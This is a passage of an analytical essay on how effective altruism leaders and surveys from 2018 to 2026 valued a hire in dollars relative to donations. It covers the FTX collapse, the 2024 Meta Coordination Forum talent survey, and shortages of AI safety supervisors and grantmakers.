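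This also limits how far more money can raise the value of a hire. Funders who would rather invest than pay for weaker projects save the next dollar for something better, so its usefulness doesn't fall to the level of those projects. Todd argued similarly on the EA Forum that extra capital makes organisations willing to pay more for staff only up to a point. But he kept his own dollar values, and in the October talk he still often preferred a good senior hire to millions of dollars a year in donations. Elsewhere in the talk, to get a single total for the money and people working on each cause, he counted a person as $100,000 a year. The two rates differ thirtyfold because one is for an exceptional hire and the other is for an average member, so readers need to know which kind of person a dollar value describes.

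Some of the money was also hard to access. FTX's founders had so far given only millions of dollars a year, and selling a large part of their stake would have driven down its price. Open Philanthropy lacked the staff to assess every small project, so applicants could go unfunded even when money was available. Arden Koehler, who worked with Todd, had observed on a podcast with colleagues that a shortage of people to assess grants looks much like a shortage of money.

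### Which causes had too much money

Todd limited his claim to longtermist work, including AI safety, and to building the movement, but his $46 billion figure covered every cause. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy expected its money to be split about equally between longtermism and global health and wellbeing. In global health, charities could still spend donations directly on malaria nets, and cash transfers could absorb billions more.

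The situation in animal welfare was less clear. Todd thought its overhang had probably grown, partly because many people in the field now worked on meat substitutes, which companies could often finance without charity. But many animal charities still said they would hire more people if they had more money, and he admitted he was not sure why.

A staff member at the research organisation Rethink Priorities replied that a typical new animal welfare researcher there might add over $1 million a year in value by improving grantmakers' decisions, but warned that people are biased about their own work and their colleagues'. They also estimated that universities spent less than $10 million a year on growing meat from animal cells, and thought that if the technology was viable, it was held back much more by a lack of money than by a lack of scientists. Todd agreed that cell-grown meat needed funding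 more than plant-based meat did. A researcher could therefore be worth $1 million in a field where some of the most promising work still lacked funds, because the value came from improving how other people's money was spent.

### Small donors and higher pay

Todd thought small donors could still be useful by backing individuals and tiny projects that Open Philanthropy had no time to consider, investing their money until the overhang had shrunk, or giving to causes such as global health.

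Commenters were more interested in pay. One asked why organisations didn't spend far more on wages if a research assistant was worth at least $400,000 a year. Todd guessed that doubling salaries would attract only about 10% more staff, and he thought high pay would damage a charity's reputation. In his example, ten employees each cost $100,000 and produce $1 million of value, for a net gain of $9 million. Doubling everyone's pay to attract an eleventh raises the value to $11 million and the cost to $2.2 million, so the net gain falls to $8.8 million. If a 20% rise attracted the eleventh person, the net gain would increase to about $9.7 million.

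The example depends heavily on the $1 million figure. Doubling the pay costs an extra $1.2 million, so it is worthwhile if one more employee produces more than that. Todd's range for supporting roles went up to $4 million. An organisation that believed the upper half of that range should have been willing to double its salaries, even if it shared his pessimism about the effect of higher pay, unless it expected the harm to its reputation to cost about $1 million a year or more. Another commenter doubted that higher pay would have so little effect, arguing that most of the movement's software engineers and consultants gave away less than half their income, so they evidently cared about money and better pay should attract more of them.

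William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours with Todd, addressed the wider question in a May 2022 EA Forum post about the movement's funding. He thought the movement could fail by spending carelessly and damaging its culture, or by being too timid to use its money. He considered the second danger less visible but thought it might be more likely.

### The collapse of FTX

That November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX as doubts spread about its finances. FTX could not pay them all and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The staff of the FTX Future Fund, which had begun making grants earlier that year, resigned the same week. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for misusing customers' money.

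In his 2021 estimate for 80,000 Hours, Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value. Without FTX, his total falls to $29.6 billion, before accounting for the steep drop in the shares behind Moskovitz's fortune. That is about three times the 2015 figure, and in Todd's illustration the number of people had also tripled. His case that money had grown faster than the number of people therefore depended on investors' valuation of FTX.

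## Valuing a hire after the collapse of FTX, 2023 to 2026

Money became scarcer after FTX failed, and this changed which people looked valuable. 80,000 Hours (2023) moved founding a new project from its priority career paths to a list of especially competitive ones, partly because funding had changed and partly because so many projects had recently started that one more would typically add less. Two years earlier, Todd had counted people who could run large projects among the movement's most valuable. 80,000 Hours also became more sceptical of highly ambitious earning to give because of the risk of harm and corruption, not because it thought donations mattered less.

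CEARCH, a group that researches causes and advises donors, measured funding for "meta" work, which helps other charitable work by recruiting people, raising money or comparing causes. Funding rose from $109 million in 2021 to $193 million in 2022, then fell to $117 million in 2023. These totals exclude FTX's own grants, some of which recipients were having to pay back. The rise and fall came largely from Open Philanthropy, whose grants for building up work on global catastrophic risks tripled in 2022 and then fell to twice their 2021 level. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* projected that the major EA funders would also spend less on AI safety in 2023 than in 2022.

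The case for earning to give revived. CEARCH suggested that young people should arguably start by earning and donating, while they have few useful skills, and move into direct work later. It also found that three funders supplied 82% of the money for meta work. A charity that depends on one of them can collapse if that funder changes its mind. It may therefore value a dollar from an independent donor more than a dollar from that funder, but indifference values don't reflect that difference.

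### Three questions in place of one

In September 2024, 39 people attended the Meta Coordination Forum in California, a successor to the Leaders Forum. Of these, 25 answered a survey that Rethink Priorities designed with the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. Most attendees led community-building organisations, and the organisers had chosen them with a focus on the movement's branding and funding. The *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, published in January 2025, split the old question about a hire into three. For each, respondents gave the amount of "financial compensation" that would make them indifferent between two outcomes.

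| What the answer measures | Wording | Mean, junior | Mean, senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice's advantage over the runner-up | "indifferent about hiring your second most preferred applicant, rather than your most preferred applicant" | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Value of filling the role | "indifferent about that role not being filled" | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| Value of a new person to the community | "indifferent between the community gaining these funds and this person joining the EA community" | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

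The questions about the runner-up and the empty role are about a typical hiring round and don't specify a time span. The community question is about someone with the same potential lifetime impact as a typical hire, so it covers a whole career.

The first choice's median advantage was $50,000 for a junior hire and $225,000 for a senior hire, about half the mean in each case. The report shows the medians for the other two questions only in charts. Rethink Priorities emphasised the means because it wanted to capture the total value of hires, but warned that means can be far above the value of a typical hire. Answers to each question typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude.

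The report doesn't give the number of answers to each question, but the means allow a good guess. If leaders answered in whole thousands of dollars, a mean of $88,737 requires 19 answers and a mean of $455,278 requires 18. The junior mean for filling the role also fits 18 answers, while the community means fit several counts.

A comment posted on the day of publication quotes the first choice's advantage over the runner-up for a junior hire as $50,737, but the rest of the report supports $88,737. It puts the average value of hiring the junior runner-up, compared with leaving the role empty, at $189,667. Subtracting this from the first choice's $272,222 leaves an advantage of about $82,600. The remaining difference would disappear if one of the 19 leaders answered $200,000 to the question comparing the first choice with the runner-up and skipped the one about the empty role.

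### What each number is useful for

The means imply that the first choice's advantage was about a third of the value of filling the role, for both junior and senior hires. The median ratios imply a smaller advantage, about a fifth for junior roles and a quarter for senior ones.

An employer can use the first choice's advantage over the next-best candidate to decide how much to spend on attracting and selecting better candidates. The value of filling the role is more relevant to deciding whether to create a post, or whether to keep searching when nobody suitable has applied. For an applicant with an offer, the right number depends on what the employer would do if the applicant declined.

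Suppose the programmer who could donate $50,000 a year is a safety institute's first choice for a junior job, and the institute is similar to the surveyed organisations. If the runner-up would otherwise get the job, the programmer's advantage is worth $50,000 at the median and about $89,000 at the mean. Both figures are at least one year's donations but well below three years' worth, and it is unclear from the survey which period to use. If the job would otherwise stay empty, the mean value is $272,000, more than three years of donations. These estimates leave out what the runner-up would do elsewhere, so they only partly solve the replaceability problem that Gordon-Brown raised in 2018.

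The community figure is about seven and a half times the value of filling the role for a junior hire and five times for a senior one. It is most useful to funders of recruitment programmes. Rethink Priorities calculated that a project might justify a budget of $2 million if it brings in one junior-level person a year who would not otherwise have joined, and $200,000 if it has a 10% chance of doing so. Rethink Priorities added that a funder might still adjust these sums for risk and for other uses of the project's resources.

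The new wording fixed some of the old problems. Leaders no longer had to guess whether the next applicant would get the job, as they did in 2016, and they imagined a hiring round instead of the loss of a trained colleague. Asking about the organisation and the community separately also made the two harder to confuse.

But leaders still had to state the compensation they would need rather than what they would pay. In the community question, the money goes into "the stock of a major EA funder", with no indication of what the funder would buy with it. The 2018 question about Open Philanthropy had the same gap.

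It is also unclear whether leaders accounted for employment costs. The median value of a junior runner-up was $95,000. Rethink Priorities thought this might be close to the cost of employing one, and suggested that hiring the runner-up might often not be worthwhile. That follows only if leaders forgot about costs. As in the earlier surveys, the compensation should come on top of the saved salary, so if leaders took the question literally, a runner-up worth $95,000 is well worth hiring.

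Attendees may well have forgotten, since they had 30 minutes for the whole survey, which also covered causes, spending rates and outreach. Jessica McCurdy, a respondent, wrote in the comments that she and many others had found the survey very hard and rushed. Another respondent, Patrick Gruban, was especially cautious about the dollar values and would have preferred a working group to estimate them.

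David Moss, who wrote the report with Willem Sleegers, pointed out that differently worded questions had produced very high values for years. He guessed that if the values were misleading, it was due more to social desirability than to confusion. That seems plausible, because few leaders would want to say in a survey that their colleagues are easy to replace. A shorter survey of other EA organisations found no sign of lower values, but only five answered the questions about hires.

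### Why the numbers do not show a fall since 2018

In 2024, the mean value of filling a senior role was about a fifth of the $7.4 million that leaders gave for a senior hire in 2018. For junior hires, it was about a quarter of the 2018 mean. Rethink Priorities cautioned that the 2018 question was about an existing employee being unable to work for anyone for three years, and did not adjust for replaceability. The respondents also differed, since the 2018 survey included several AI safety organisations while the 2024 forum was mainly for community builders.

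The 2024 community value for a senior person, $7.3 million, is almost the same as the 2018 mean, but this doesn't show that valuations were stable, because the two figures measure different things. The 2024 figure is the gain to the community over a career, while the 2018 figure is a loss over three years.

Even if the survey questions had been identical, the dollar figures would have been hard to compare. Scarcer money after FTX collapsed could lower the dollar value of the same work, just as a funding overhang could raise it, with no change in what staff achieved.

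### Room for more money

The survey also asked each organisation how large a one-year grant it would request from a rich new funder willing to keep giving until the next dollar did half as much good as one does now. The answers totalled $86.25 million, with a mean of $7.8 million and a median of $5 million, which implies that 11 organisations were counted. The total excludes one very high answer from a respondent who would have passed the money on to other groups. The $86.25 million is almost three-quarters of all the meta funding CEARCH found for 2023, although the two figures may not cover the same kinds of work.

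The median organisation could apparently spend $5 million more in a year before the last dollar became half as useful. This helps answer an old objection, that leaders name high values for staff because their organisations have little use for more money. If leaders at such an organisation answered both questions consistently, diminishing returns could account for at most half of an answer of $1.45 million for a senior hire.

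Vasco Grilo, a commenter, used the survey to argue that leaders overrated recruitment compared with funding. He divided the community value of a junior person by the first choice's advantage and got 40 jobs, or 121 years of work at three years per job. He had used the wrong figure for the advantage, $50,737. The correct figure, $88,737, gives 23 jobs and 69 years, which is still far too long for a junior career.

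Moss replied that the value of filling a role was the better comparison, and that it gave a typical ratio of about five, which is a believable number of jobs. People may also become more productive later, or do useful things outside their jobs. Grilo answered that most employers would hire a less qualified candidate. As in Gordon-Brown's example, how much this reduces the community's gain depends on what the displaced candidate does instead.

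Grilo advised people considering earning to give that they should ask the recruiter the question about the runner-up. An employer who has just compared real candidates is better placed to answer than a leader imagining a typical hiring round, and can say whether the job would otherwise stay empty. But the recruiter has a reason to flatter the person they want to hire.

### Supervisors and grantmakers in AI safety

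No newer survey with dollar values for a hire seems to have appeared by late 2026. More recent evidence about AI safety comes from interviews and funders' accounts, and points to a shortage of experienced people.

MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Many technical organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, even when they had the money to hire them. They therefore chose people who needed little supervision, and relied heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trusted. Three months working with someone was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who did well only under close guidance. An employer who can't tell them apart can't reliably value its first choice's advantage over the runner-up.

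The interviews were qualitative, but MATS trains many junior researchers and had little reason to understate the demand for them. Its findings imply that a junior's value depends on who is available to supervise them, and that a senior researcher's value includes the juniors they make it possible to hire. Interviewees also expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years. Even so, MATS's *Recruiting Lead*, a job advertisement from August 2026, describes plans to double the organisation's team and fill more than 40 roles a year. In 2019, 80,000 Hours counted only 20 to 40 openings a year across all the organisations it surveyed.

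Funders reported a similar shortage among grantmakers. Julian Hazell estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigated AI safety grants full-time. He had just left Coefficient Giving, where he had seen promising proposals wait or fail because nobody had time to assess them.

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, his former colleague Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2026), expected Coefficient Giving to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI work that year. He thought a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. He wrote that when a strong candidate declined an offer, the post often stayed empty rather than going to someone slightly weaker. The relevant number for such jobs is therefore the value of filling the role.

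That value is less than $30 million, because the money is still there a year later. A grantmaker who prevents the delay adds $3 million if it would have made the grants 10% less useful, or $15 million if it would have made them half as useful. Both figures are well above the 2024 mean for filling a senior role, even though Coefficient Giving has hired some of its grantmakers straight from university.

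Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, and commenters were sceptical. The blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could put another $10 million to good use, and asked why a funder with so much money needed more staff to support them. Like critics in 2018, he also warned that such appeals lead thousands of able people to apply for jobs they have no chance of getting. Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that there was already one grantmaker for every 28 people in the field, and suggested that some grantmakers should move into direct work.

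Muehlhauser replied that new staff would mostly work out what the field lacked and find founders to provide it, which takes far longer than assessing applications. He confirmed that recent graduates could do the job, but Coefficient Giving could hire only so many before it needed more experienced managers. Some good organisations still had funding gaps because his team had no time to reassess them. Others wanted a wider range of donors, and money from outside Coefficient Giving was scarcer. An AI safety organisation could therefore have good reason to want the programmer's $50,000 a year even while its largest funder struggled to spend its own money.
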